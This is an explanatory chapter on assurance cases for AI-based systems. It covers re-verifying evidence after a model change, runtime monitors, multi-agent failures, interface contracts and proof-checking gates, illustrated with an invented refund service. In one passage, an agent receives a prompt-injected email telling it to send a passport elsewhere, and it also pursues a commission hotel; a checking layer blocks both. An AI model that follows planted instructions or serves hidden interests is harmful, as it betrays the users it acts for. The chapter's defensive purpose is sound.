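In a smaller 2018 study, Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, interviewed nine and then asked them to rate the benefits and difficulties that had come up. On a scale from 1 to 5, better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety both averaged 3.86. Help with new systems that have no regulations yet came next, at 3.71. Participants considered the size of large cases the greatest difficulty, followed by keeping a case up to date when the software changes.

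The ranking of the benefits means little because the averages are consistent with only seven answers, in which case one person changing a rating by one point would account for the difference between 3.86 and 3.71. Diemert and colleagues also recruited through their own professional networks, and people who have spent years on assurance cases may be inclined to value them.

The samples may not represent ordinary practice either. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had used a structured notation such as GSN, but *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) describes free text as the typical approach in industry.

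These studies measured the main benefits only through people's perceptions. They show that experienced people find assurance cases useful for communicating and for thinking through a system's safety. Neither study compared systems that had an assurance case with similar systems that did not, so neither shows whether the method prevents failures.

### Authors who argue for the answer they want

A company that needs approval for its product usually writes the assurance case itself. The company can choose the top claim, how to divide it into subclaims and which evidence to include, and it has a strong incentive to stop once the argument looks complete. Some of the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed considered the method dangerously flexible for this reason. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm how people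 form beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That describes good practice but does not remove the incentive to neglect it. Replacing safety cases with risk reports would not remove that incentive either. Anthropic's Risk Report had much the same structure as a safety case, and the company wrote it about its own models.

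A more practical answer is to record the doubts in the case itself. Version 3 of GSN has symbols for challenges, and SACM can mark a claim as defeated. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to a claim, such as one based on a bank statement that shows a refund to a closed account. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the argument without showing that the claim is false. The overnight delay in entering phone closures is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason to believe A1, even if no customer has yet benefited from the delay.

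A participant in the study by Diemert and colleagues gave the most striking report in favour of this practice. The participant's organisation had written a safety case for each release of a product. When the team began to record doubts systematically, it found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and any careful review might have found some of the same problems. But the report is more informative than a general statement that defeaters are useful, because it describes specific faults that people had overlooked.

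Recording doubts has its own problems. Nobody has a clear rule for when to stop looking for them. Some practitioners also worry that if resolved doubts stay in the finished case, readers unfamiliar with the practice may take them for admissions of failure. Deleting them would hide what the writers had considered, so adding a short explanation seems better.

Counting doubts can also mislead. One proposed measure is the fraction of doubts raised that have been resolved. Suppose the refund case lists three doubts and the shop has resolved all but the one about phone closures. Splitting one of the resolved doubts into ten smaller ones raises the score from two out of three to 11 out of 12, even though the service is still as likely to refund a closed account overnight.

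The people who wrote the argument are also unlikely to think of the doubts they missed. Recording doubts works best when someone with different knowledge and no stake in approval can add them, and the writers cannot delete them. For the refund service, the most useful critic might be a call-centre worker who knows when staff enter the closures.

### Language models as reviewers

Outside reviewers are expensive, and assurance cases can be long. Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 reviewed four published cases against four criteria: how easy the argument is to follow, whether it obeys the notation's rules, whether it is fully expressed, and how well it withstands criticism. The test used three styles of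 instruction and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

The better reviews were specific. In an assurance case for a pump that delivers painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the goal "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no supporting evidence, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Detailed instructions helped all four models, which tended to give generic advice when given only a brief request.

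The models also made simple clerical mistakes. Some reviews referred to elements that were not in the case. Two of the cases used the same label for different elements. Ordinary software could find all the duplicates, but the models sometimes failed to list them all, even when instructed to.

The models' scores for the same cases hardly agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. These values are low partly because kappa tends to be low when scores cluster, and every average score lay between 2.5 and 3.75 on a five-point scale.

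Much stronger models have appeared since, so the error rates are out of date, but judging the reviews is still difficult. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case. One of the researchers rated all 960 reviews for usefulness, accuracy and detail, so the favourable ratings are one person's perceptions.

Planting known faults would give a firmer answer. The shop could delete A1 from the refund case, attach a proof about the wrong release, and count how many reviewers noticed each change. It could give the same altered case to people and to models. A reviewer could notice the wrong release just by reading carefully, but would have to know, or think to ask, how closures reach the database in order to object to A1 itself.

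## Which evidence still holds after the system changes

The shop plans to replace the language model in the payments agent, which will turn release 3.3 of the refund service into release 3.4. The shop has ten evidence records about release 3.3. Renewing all ten would take 200 hours of staff time, but if the shop renewed none, it would be relying partly on tests of a model the service no longer uses. Impact analysis means working out which claims and records a change may have affected. Incremental re-verification means renewing those records and keeping the rest.

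### The steps of incremental re-verification

The procedure has five steps:

1. List what each result depends on, such as a model, a prompt, a database or the bank's settings.
2. Compare the new system with the version that each record describes.
3. Follow the dependencies from every changed part to the records and claims that rely on it.
4. Mark each record and claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
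5. Renew the evidence that no longer holds, in an order that reflects risk and cost.

The comparison in step 2 may have to go back several releases. If the shop compared each release only with the previous one, twenty small changes could each look harmless even though together they made an old test irrelevant.

In step 4, a claim gets the weakest mark among the things that support it. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give this rule a formal basis. If the marks run from invalid (lowest) through uncertain to valid (highest), then

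mark of a claim = min(mark of the argument, marks of everything the argument relies on)

One invalid record therefore invalidates the claim above it, meaning that the assurance case no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a format for carrying out these steps, called the Evidence Validity Register. Each entry lists the parts that a result depends on and how important each one is to it. The entry also gives the date of the evidence, a date for review and the events that would void the result. A default table then sets the response to a change:

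| Importance of the part to the result | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Evidence marked "review" needs a person to confirm that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" cannot support new decisions until somebody reruns the test, but it can still support an existing authorisation until a stated deadline. A record with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, because otherwise the least informative records would remain valid after every change.

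Srivastava applies the register to an invented refund agent with four records. After a major model change, one record becomes invalid, one needs retesting, one needs review, and one is unaffected. The dependencies behind these results are assumptions chosen to reproduce them, so the example shows only that the rules give definite answers. The register is one researcher's proposal and has not been tested on a real system.

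### Ten records and one new model

The invented records below describe release 3.3. Before launching it, the shop fixed the delay in recording phone closures and made the database lock an account during a payment.

| Record | What it shows | Depends on | Hours to renew | Mark after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-0501 | The records agent reports each account's status correctly | Records agent, accounts database | 20 | Valid |
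| R-0502 | The bank accepts payment orders only from the gate | Bank's settings, permissions | 30 | Valid |
| R-0503 | The gate refuses accounts listed as closed | Gate's code | 1 | Valid |
| R-0504 | Closures reach the database before money can leave | Accounts database, closure procedure | 24 | Valid |
| R-0505 | The planning agent chooses the right action | Planning agent | 25 | Valid |
| R-0506 | The payments agent orders the right amount | Payments agent | 10 | Invalid |
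| R-0507 | The service does not issue store credit when the gate refuses a payment | All three agents, gate | 20 | Invalid |
| R-0508 | The service resolves 98 percent of 500 varied requests correctly | Whole service | 30 | Invalid |
| R-0509 | Staff rated 200 messages to customers as clear | Planning agent, possibly the payments agent's wording | 30 | Uncertain |
| R-0510 | An alarm reports refunds above £200 within five minutes | Alarm's code, possibly the format of the payments agent's log | 10 | Uncertain |

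The shop spends three hours comparing the releases and following the dependencies, then an hour on each uncertain record. It finds that the messages to customers come from fixed templates, so R-0509 still holds. R-0510 no longer holds because the new model writes "GBP 250" in the log where the old one wrote "£250", and the alarm cannot parse the new format. The shop corrects the alarm and retests it.

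The shop keeps six records and renews four. The renewals take 70 hours and the analysis takes five, so the shop saves 125 of the 200 hours. This doesn't include the time needed to keep the dependency lists up to date, which could be considerable for a service that changes every week.

The claim that the service never refunds a closed account still holds after the change, because none of the evidence for it (R-0502, R-0503 and R-0504) depends on a language model. Somebody still has to replace the old bill of materials in the assurance case. Rerunning the proof in R-0503 takes only an hour, so the shop might as well do it.

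The shop should renew R-0506 first. A payments agent that ordered refunds in the wrong amounts could lose money on every refund, and the gate would not catch the error. The test also takes only 10 hours, so if the new model fails it, the shop can abandon the model before spending 50 hours on R-0507 and R-0508.

### Why untouched evidence might still hold

The saving depends on the following argument:

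- Premise 1: Each record lists every part of the deployment that could change its result.
- Premise 2: The shop knows about every change.
- Premise 3: Parts affect one another only through interfaces that the shop has listed.
- Conclusion: If no change reaches a record through the listed parts and interfaces, repeating the test would give the same result, apart from chance.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest because the record of a poor test is still poor. The deployment also includes its surroundings, so customers belong on the list. Fraudsters who learn a new trick can make an old test misleading even if the shop changes nothing, so it makes sense to give records a review date.

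A silent model update makes premise 2 false. As Lee and colleagues point out, an owner cannot freeze a model that an outside supplier controls. If the records agent used an alias, and the supplier replaced the model behind it in the week the shop changed the payments agent, the shop would see only one of the two changes and wrongly keep R-0501. The shop could avoid this by treating every alias as changed whenever it prepares a release, which would take 20 more hours in the example.

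Shared memory violates premise 3. Suppose the three agents keep notes about customers in a common file, and the new payments model starts adding "account checked" after each refund. The records agent reads the note on the customer's next request and skips its look-up. The records agent's model, prompt and tools have not changed, so R-0501 is still marked valid even though the behaviour it describes has changed.

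The shop could list the shared file as an interface between all three agents. The change would then also affect R-0501 and R-0505, and the total would rise from 75 to 120 hours. The shop could instead stop the payments agent from writing to the file, which would give the agents less information but keep more of the evidence. How much evidence still holds after a change therefore depends partly on how the designers separated the parts.

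*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) explains when engineers can update one learned component without re-verifying everything. The new component must meet the old one's interface contracts, and the information it passes on must keep the same meaning. If that meaning changes, several claims may become invalid at once. For example, the database might replace the status "closed" with "closed by customer" and "closed by shop". The proof in R-0503 would still be correct, because the gate would still refuse any account listed as "closed", but no account would have that status any more.

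Premise 1 fails after retraining if the shop tries to divide a model's behaviour into separate parts. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) warns that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. If a supplier announces that a new version differs only in how it handles suspected fraud, the shop's old results on amounts and currencies may therefore no longer hold. The ten-record example avoids this problem by treating the model as a single part, so that any change to it affects every record that depends on it.

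Srivastava's table has the same weakness. "Minor" describes how much the supplier altered, which may be a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. For a language model, it is safer to treat every update as major until tests show otherwise.

Picardi and colleagues hope to reuse some evidence by freezing part of a neural network and retraining the rest. Evidence about the original training data, such as checks that people labelled it correctly, could then still apply. Results about the model's outputs are harder to reuse because the outputs also pass through the retrained part. In 2023 the team did not yet have a strategy for assuring partly retrained models.

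### Changes that affect the argument itself

An assurance case can fail after a change even if all its evidence is still valid. Suppose the shop argues that the service handles every account status correctly, with one test for "open" and one for "closed". Adding a "suspended" status would not affect either test, but the tests would no longer cover every status.

Murphy and colleagues deal with this by going through the case twice. They first work down from the top claim, updating the claims to refer to the new system and checking whether each argument still has all the subclaims it needs. They then start from the evidence and carry the marks upwards. In their example, the case covers a system with three alarm states, and a redesign adds a fourth. The evidence about the first three is reusable, but the top claim needs revision because nothing covers the new state.

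The method can sometimes check whether a proof still holds by comparing the old and new models, which can be much faster than rerunning the proof. Murphy and colleagues also prove that, under their definitions, if the final mark is "valid", the remaining case still supports its top claim.

That guarantee has two limits. The software can check only arguments built from a formal template. It marks any handwritten argument, and everything below it, as uncertain, so a typical free-text case would gain little. The method also assumes that evidence for a claim never goes out of date if the claim does not refer to a model of the system. In the paper's example, one such claim is that a formula correctly expresses a requirement. The evidence for that claim is expert opinion, which an expert might well reconsider after seeing a new kind of alarm.

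The method was designed for product lines, which are families of products that share many parts. If the shop sold other shops its refund service with ten optional features, there could be up to 1,024 versions. Writing a case for each would be impractical, so Murphy and colleagues use one case, with each part labeled with the versions it applies to. After a change, each part can be valid for some versions and invalid or uncertain for others. A fault in the store-credit feature would affect only the versions that include that feature. The team demonstrated its tool on a family of medical devices.

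### Evidence from systems in use

Picardi and colleagues trace the idea of updating safety cases during operation to a 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases by Denney, Pai and Habli, which did not address learned components. Researchers have since developed the idea further. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a method in which engineers start with estimated probabilities, revise them using events counted in operation, and pass the new figures through the safety case. Another method, ReASSURE, identifies the parts of a case that an update affects and uses cost estimates to rank which evidence to renew first. ENTRUST covers systems that can change their own configuration.

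Much of the new evidence comes from runtime monitors, programs that watch a system in use. Picardi and colleagues derive them from the assurance case by asking which changes would invalidate its argument. If the case for a speech recogniser relies on training data from adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. For the refund service, a monitor could compare payments with the original closure requests, because one that used only the accounts database would repeat any errors there.

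The absence of alarms is evidence only if the monitor would have detected a problem. If the monitor caught every wrong refund, 3,000 independent payments with no alarms would put the upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds at about 0.1 percent. Srivastava calculates for the invented refund agent that ten successful drills out of ten are compatible with a detection rate of only 69 percent. At that detection rate, the bound rises to about 0.14 percent, with somewhat less than 95 percent confidence. Some designs therefore add monitors that check other monitors.

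Most monitors report only whether the system has broken a rule. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that they usually do not quantify confidence in the probability of failure. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties cannot be monitored directly because they depend on hidden states or future events. The shop can detect a payment to a closed account, but it cannot observe whether the payments agent would resist a trick nobody has tried.

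Monitors also need to be linked to the argument that their results support or weaken. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of SMIRK, an automotive system whose developers combined a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulations and records that an auditor could use.

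### The continuous assurance framework of November 2025

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework to make those connections. It uses one assurance case throughout design, operation and later changes. Annotations on each goal specify how software should maintain it. They can name the monitor for an assumption, set a minimum level of confidence, give the estimated cost of new evidence, or mark evidence that is still missing.

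The framework has two kinds of monitor. An assumption monitor checks conditions the designers assumed, such as the quality of sensor data. If a condition fails, the software marks the goal as reopened and attaches the log. A confidence monitor tracks a goal's score and reopens the goal if the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.

After an update, engineers collect the changes to the system, the monitors' logs, any incident reports and the reopened goals. They sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. Cost and importance to safety then determine which evidence to renew first and whether to use proof, simulation or manual review.

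Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. It visits four points in a fixed order, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. The team built mathematical models of the robot and used a tool called FDR4 to check every state that the model of its safety controller could reach. This confirmed that the controller could not get stuck. They used another tool, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone.

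| Part of the framework | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the robot's control logic | Done; engineers link the results to the case by hand |
| Calculations of risk with PRISM | Done |
| Regeneration of arguments from PRISM results | Built and shown on the robot scenario |
| Annotations | Defined; engineers add them by hand |
| Monitors that reopen claims | Future work |
| Automatic impact analysis and selective renewal | Future work |

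The regeneration tool is a plugin for Eclipse, a program for writing software. When an engineer saves the file that lists the required properties, the plugin runs PRISM and writes a new argument, with one goal for each property and PRISM's result as evidence for that goal. This avoids copying errors. As described, however, the plugin watches only the properties file, so editing the model of the robot would not regenerate the argument.

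The plugin also reruns the checks without working out which ones a change has affected. That is sensible when the checks take seconds, but it means the robot scenario does not test incremental re-verification, which is still only a detailed plan in the framework.

### Automatic release gates

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI-26, 2026) puts re-verification into the software that builds and releases AI systems. Each result becomes a machine-readable assertion that records the property, how it was measured, the value, the conditions, a written description and a digest of the tested file. When a part changes, the software finds every assertion that depends on it, recalculates those and reuses the rest. A release gate then compares the assertions with the company's policy and blocks any version that falls short.

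Zhao's worked example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The first 8,000 documents have an accuracy of 95 percent, and the company adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80 percent. The software does not test the combined collection but calculates a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The arithmetic is right if accuracy means the share of correct documents and the original figures are reliable. But the result is a weaker guide to the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. If most customers ask about topics covered only by the new documents, the relevant accuracy is closer to 80 percent. A rule for combining old results can therefore produce a precise figure for an untested system.

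Monitoring continues after release. In the example, the share of answers with factual errors rises from 2 to 5 percent. The policy requires an alert at 3 percent and a return to the previous version above 4 percent. But Zhao suggests that the errors increased because customers had started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. The previous version would get the same questions, so reverting might not help. Its test results would also be based on the questions that customers used to ask.

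The continuous-evolution pattern of Lee and colleagues, a reusable outline for safety cases, makes the update itself the subject of the argument. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support it:

- The company followed a formal procedure for changes and can undo the update.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline in safety.
- Measurements from live use stay within limits that the company set in advance, which some regulators can approve beforehand.
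- An audit trail shows that somebody checked and approved the revised safety case.

The second requirement is too weak. If the old version passed 49 of 50 tests and the new one passed 45, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual level, even though failures rose from one to five. Almost any update would pass if the test were small enough. The shop should instead decide how large a decline it could accept and require evidence that the real decline is smaller, a method that Lee and colleagues use elsewhere. It should also compare new versions with a fixed standard, because each release could be slightly worse than the one before and still pass a comparison with it.

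### Retesting too much or too little

Impact analysis can mistakenly send valid evidence for retesting, which wastes money, or keep evidence that no longer holds, which may let a dangerous fault through. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found existing analyses tend to be too pessimistic and cause unnecessary work.

For a single record, the decision can be approximated with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the change has introduced a fault that a retest would find, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of the retest. Retesting is worthwhile if

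p × L > c

Suppose renewing R-0501 costs £1,000, and the shop thinks there is a 2 percent chance of such a fault. Retesting is worthwhile if the fault would cost more than £50,000. The 2 percent estimate is the weak point because it depends on the same dependency list that may be wrong. Some harms cannot sensibly be priced, and a company may reasonably insist on retesting for those regardless of the calculation.

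Relying on outdated evidence is also harder to notice than running unnecessary tests. Unnecessary tests appear in the budget every month, while outdated evidence looks the same as good evidence until something fails. Managers who respond only to visible costs will therefore tend to test too little. But excessive testing can also be dangerous if it delays a security fix or leads staff to skip the process.

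Random checks would make the hidden error easier to find. At each release, the shop could choose one of its six kept records at random and renew it anyway, which would take about 22 hours on average. If one of the six was out of date, it would have about a 60 percent chance of being chosen within five releases. The shop would also learn from a failed check that its list of dependencies might be wrong, which is more useful than learning about one bad record.

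### Judgement inside automatic updates

A common worry is that automatic updating makes old judgements look new. A regenerated case has a new date, even if nobody has reconsidered its assumptions for a year. People still decided which dependencies to list, which changes count as minor and how to combine results, but a reader of the case may see only the resulting marks.

For example, according to the English description of one property, warning-level radiation always makes the inspection robot enter its slower Caution mode. The formula, as printed, requires only that the robot is in Caution mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored the second could satisfy it. The plugin could recheck that formula after every edit without anyone noticing that it doesn't match the description.

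Picardi and colleagues therefore leave impact assessment to people. They want assessors to understand the safety case and why each monitor exists, and to record how they reached their conclusion. However, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI systems may change too quickly for people to maintain the case by hand. Manual maintenance is also prone to error, so putting a person in charge of every step would not guarantee better judgement.

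Automation makes more sense for steps that have a definite answer. Software can compare digests, follow listed dependencies and rerun proofs more reliably than a tired engineer. People should decide whether the list is complete, what an uncertain mark means and whether a formula expresses the requirement. Zheng and colleagues regard the rules for updating evidence as an open research problem, so a company that automates these decisions now is relying on its own rules.

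Zhao suggests adding signed expert reviews, which the release gate would require alongside the automatic results. These reviews also need dependencies. When the shop keeps R-0509, it should record who inspected the message templates and why that person considered the old ratings still valid. If the shop later lets the payments agent write its own messages, that approval should lapse, just as a test result would.

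## Evidence about several agents working together

Suppose that in an earlier release of the refund service, before the shop added the gate, the planning agent kept each status report for a week to avoid repeat look-ups. The shop tested the three agents separately, and all three passed. The records agent gave the right status in all 500 look-ups. The planning agent never approved a refund when the reported status was "closed". The payments agent always sent the approved amount to the approved account.

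On Monday a customer returned a lamp, and the records agent correctly reported that her account was open. She closed the account on Tuesday and returned a second lamp on Wednesday. The planning agent approved the second refund using Monday's report, and the payments agent sent the money to the closed account.

None of the tests could have found this fault, because the people testing the planning agent wrote the status reports themselves, so every report was current. More tests of the same kind would also have missed it.

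The gate now stops such payments, but it does not prevent other joint failures, such as two agents sending a customer messages that are reasonable individually but contradict each other.

### Why separate results do not add up

Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. It also proves that no algorithm can predict, for every possible agent with unrestricted tools, whether the agent will run a dangerous program. If the agent's memory, data and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computation. These results rule out a general method for turning three agents' certificates into a certificate for the system. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular system if they restrict how its agents interact.

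Experiments show that one agent's error can spread easily. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang (2026) simulated systems in which one agent combines the reports of others. Five models in that role were almost never unsafe on their own, but they repeated a corrupted agent's error in 751 of 757 trials. Wang concludes that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, but the lamp refund suggests that it can be even less safe, since none of the three agents in that case was weak.

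However, a failure in a multi-agent system can come from one agent alone. A review of 197 works, *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), warns that researchers can easily mistake a multi-agent setting for evidence of a multi-agent effect. The shop can check by rerunning Wednesday's request with a fresh status report. If the planning agent then refuses the refund, the fault lies in how the agents share information. If it still approves, the planning agent has a fault of its own.

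### What a system-level record adds

A test record for the whole service needs entries that a record for one agent can leave out. The invented entries below describe the release that failed.

| Entry | Refund service | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The records agent reports status, the planning agent approves refunds, and the payments agent sends money | One agent doing another's job |
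| Messages | The planning agent exchanges messages with both other agents, which cannot contact each other | Instructions arriving by another route |
| Shared resources | The accounts database, the store of status reports, and the language model behind the planning and records agents | One agent changing what another reads, or two agents making the same mistake |
| Permissions | Only the payments agent can order payments; only the planning agent can write to the store | An agent with more power than its role needs |
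| Assumptions about other agents | The planning agent assumes that a stored report is still true; the payments agent assumes that every approval rests on a true report | The fault behind the lamp refund |

Roles are more useful if software can check whether agents follow them. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, define a role as a list of permitted actions and a list of obligations. They can then measure an agent's drift from its role as the share of its steps that were not on the permitted list.

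The assumptions are the hardest entries to write, because people rarely notice what they take for granted. Listing everything the testers simulated is a practical way to find them. If the testers gave the planning agent handwritten reports, they assumed that real reports would be as accurate and as recent.

### Interface contracts

An interface contract turns such an assumption into something another agent has to guarantee. Computer scientists developed this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, for programs that run at the same time and can interfere with one another. In its simplest form, the inference rule has two premises:

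- Premise 1: In any surroundings, agent R guarantees A.
- Premise 2: In any surroundings where A holds, agent P guarantees G.
- Conclusion: R and P together guarantee G.

For the refund service, R is the records agent and P is the payments agent. Suppose for now that status reports go directly from one to the other. Their contracts could be:

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | None about other agents | Every report gives the account's true status at the time stamped on it |
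| Payments agent | Every report gives the account's true status at the time stamped on it | Money leaves only for an account that was open at some moment in the previous five seconds |

The payments agent can keep its guarantee by refusing any refund without an "open" report stamped in the previous five seconds. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Suppose money leaves for an account at 10:02:00.
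2. The payments agent must have had a report stamped between 10:01:55 and 10:02:00 that said "open".
3. By the records agent's guarantee, the account really was open at the stamped time.
4. The account was therefore open at some moment in the previous five seconds.

A report from Monday would fail at step 2. But the conclusion is still slightly weaker than the shop's rule, because the customer could close her account during those five seconds. To prevent this, the shop needs a contract with the database, for example one that requires it to keep an account open for ten seconds after any look-up that returns "open".

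In the real service, the reports pass through the planning agent, so that agent needs a contract too. It has to pass on each report without changing the status or the time. If the records agent's software signs its reports, the payments agent's software can check that neither was changed.

The shop can use the rule to decide what to test, but the rule does not show that a language model satisfies its contract. The shop should put the five-second check in ordinary code, which can compare two times reliably, and not in the payments agent's prompt.

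### Contracts that depend on each other

The method becomes unreliable when each agent's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose the database marks an account as open again whenever a payment reaches it. The records agent's reports are then true only if nobody has paid a closed account:

- If no closed account has received money, every report is true.
- If every report is true, no closed account receives money.

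These two statements don't show that the service works correctly, because neither establishes that its own condition holds. Both are also true of a service that issues false reports and pays closed accounts.

Putting the events in order solves the problem, because each guarantee then relies only on earlier events. Suppose the engineers can show that each report is true if no earlier payment went to a closed account, and that each payment is correct if all earlier reports were true. No payments come before the first report, so that report is true. The first payment is therefore correct, which makes the next report true, and so on.

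This argument works for promises that something bad will never happen, but not for promises that something good will eventually happen. For example, if the records agent waits for a payment order before it looks up an account, and the payments agent waits for a status report before it prepares an order, both can wait forever without violating their contracts, and the customer gets nothing.

### Proofs, isolation and responsibility in one case

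*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to hold an agent to a contract without trusting the agent. Before a payment or other operation can run, the agent must supply a proof that the operation respects the contract however the outside service behaves, as long as the service keeps to its description. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and blocks the operation if the proof is wrong.

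In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it cannot prove that the booking is allowed because the hotel has no qualifying rating. It then receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport elsewhere, and again cannot prove that this is allowed. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

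Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds throughout, even for a malicious agent, under assumptions about the system around the agent. One is isolation, meaning the agent can affect what the contract protects only through the Airlock's tools. Engineers can then analyse the tools once and apply the results to every agent. The analysis would not apply if an agent could reach the bank another way.

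The tools come in reusable modules, such as one for payments or one for bookings, and each module has its own proof. Engineers can combine two modules' proofs only if running one module causes no change that the other's proof ruled out. The modules are sets of tools rather than agents, but the lamp refund broke a similar condition. The status changed between report and approval, which the planning agent's tests had ruled out.

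Ciliberto and colleagues collect all the conditions in an assurance case and give each one or more of four tags. "Proof" means that a mathematical argument establishes the condition from stated premises. "Assigned responsibility" means that a named party has promised to maintain it. "Mitigation" means that tests, checks or monitoring reduce the risk, and "accepted risk" means that the parties know about a gap and go ahead anyway. A version for the refund service might include these entries:

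| Condition | Tag | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment program records each order before sending it | Proof | The shop's engineers |
| The agents can reach the bank only through the Airlock | Assigned responsibility | The Airlock's operator |
| The bank refuses orders without the Airlock's credentials | Assigned responsibility | The bank |
| The database returns the status of the right account | Mitigation: software compares each reply with the request | The shop's database team |
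| The contract covers every harm that matters to the insurer | Accepted risk | The shop and the insurer |

This layout gives every assumption an owner, who has to respond if the assumption turns out to be false. It also helps with impact analysis, since the arguments that depend on the bank's access rules are easy to find when those rules change. But Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing to answer for a service's failures does not show that the service works. The bank's entry would still need evidence like record R-0502, the audit of which payment orders the bank accepts.

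Isolation also has limits. If the agent's model runs on an outside supplier's computers, the supplier receives whatever the agent reads, even though the Airlock checks every action. The Airlock also cannot fix a badly written contract. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would permit a useless trip.

The published design covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, but they have not yet measured whether agents can find the necessary proofs in time or whether people can write contracts that match their intentions.

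### Contracts with probabilities

Language models can respond differently to the same request, so an agent may keep its contract only most of the time. In the May 2026 position paper *Position*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues therefore argue that contracts for such agents should state probabilities. They divide the checks on a single agent into three layers. The first checks the plan against the user's instructions and policies, the second checks that the surroundings are suitable, and the third checks the actions as the agent carries them out. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's guarantee as its assumption.

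The same idea gives a version of the assume-guarantee rule with probabilities:

P(G) ≥ P(A) × P(G given A)

Suppose the records agent's report is true for 99 percent of requests, and the payments agent acts correctly in 99.5 percent of the cases where the report is true. The service then acts correctly for at least 98.5 percent of requests. Testing the payments agent with only true reports measures P(G given A), but doesn't show what happens when a report is false.

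If the shop knows only how often each part succeeds, it can add up the failure rates, as with risk bounds, to get an upper limit on how often at least one part fails. Three parts that each succeed 99 percent of the time will all succeed together at least 97 percent of the time. With 20 such parts, that guaranteed minimum falls to 80 percent, and with 100 it falls to zero.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer a tighter bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, it is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose a fault in a shared model makes all three fail together in 1 percent of runs, and they never fail otherwise. The system is safe 99 percent of the time, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.97 + 3 × 0.01, or 100 percent. Adding back the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives 99 percent, and this version of the bound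 is always valid.

Estimating the probabilities is harder than combining them. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so 1,000 steps from ten runs are not 1,000 independent observations. The probabilities must also be estimated again when the model changes, even though the wording of the contracts stays the same. Estimates based on ordinary requests do not hold against fraud. Stale reports might cause only one wrong refund in 10,000 ordinary requests, but a fraudster who discovers the fault can trigger it every time.

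Contracts with probabilities therefore suit requirements that tolerate occasional failures, such as choosing the right reply template. The closed-account rule is a poor fit, so the shop should rely on a check in ordinary code for it. Bensalem and colleagues consider the extension to several agents an open problem, because one agent can mislead another without giving it an openly malicious instruction. They suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction to a verified person.

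### Traces of whole runs

Contracts are useful only if someone can tell when an agent breaks one. The framework Paduraru and colleagues published in March 2026 records each run as a Message-Action Trace. The entry for each step lists the acting agent and its role, a filtered summary of the system's state, the action, the result, links to the information the agent relied on, and the verdicts of the checks that applied.

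Some checks cover a single step, such as whether an agent had permission to use a tool. Others cover the run so far. For example, one requires a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. Another requires the amount of unfinished work to fall at least once within a set number of steps, which would detect two agents waiting for each other.

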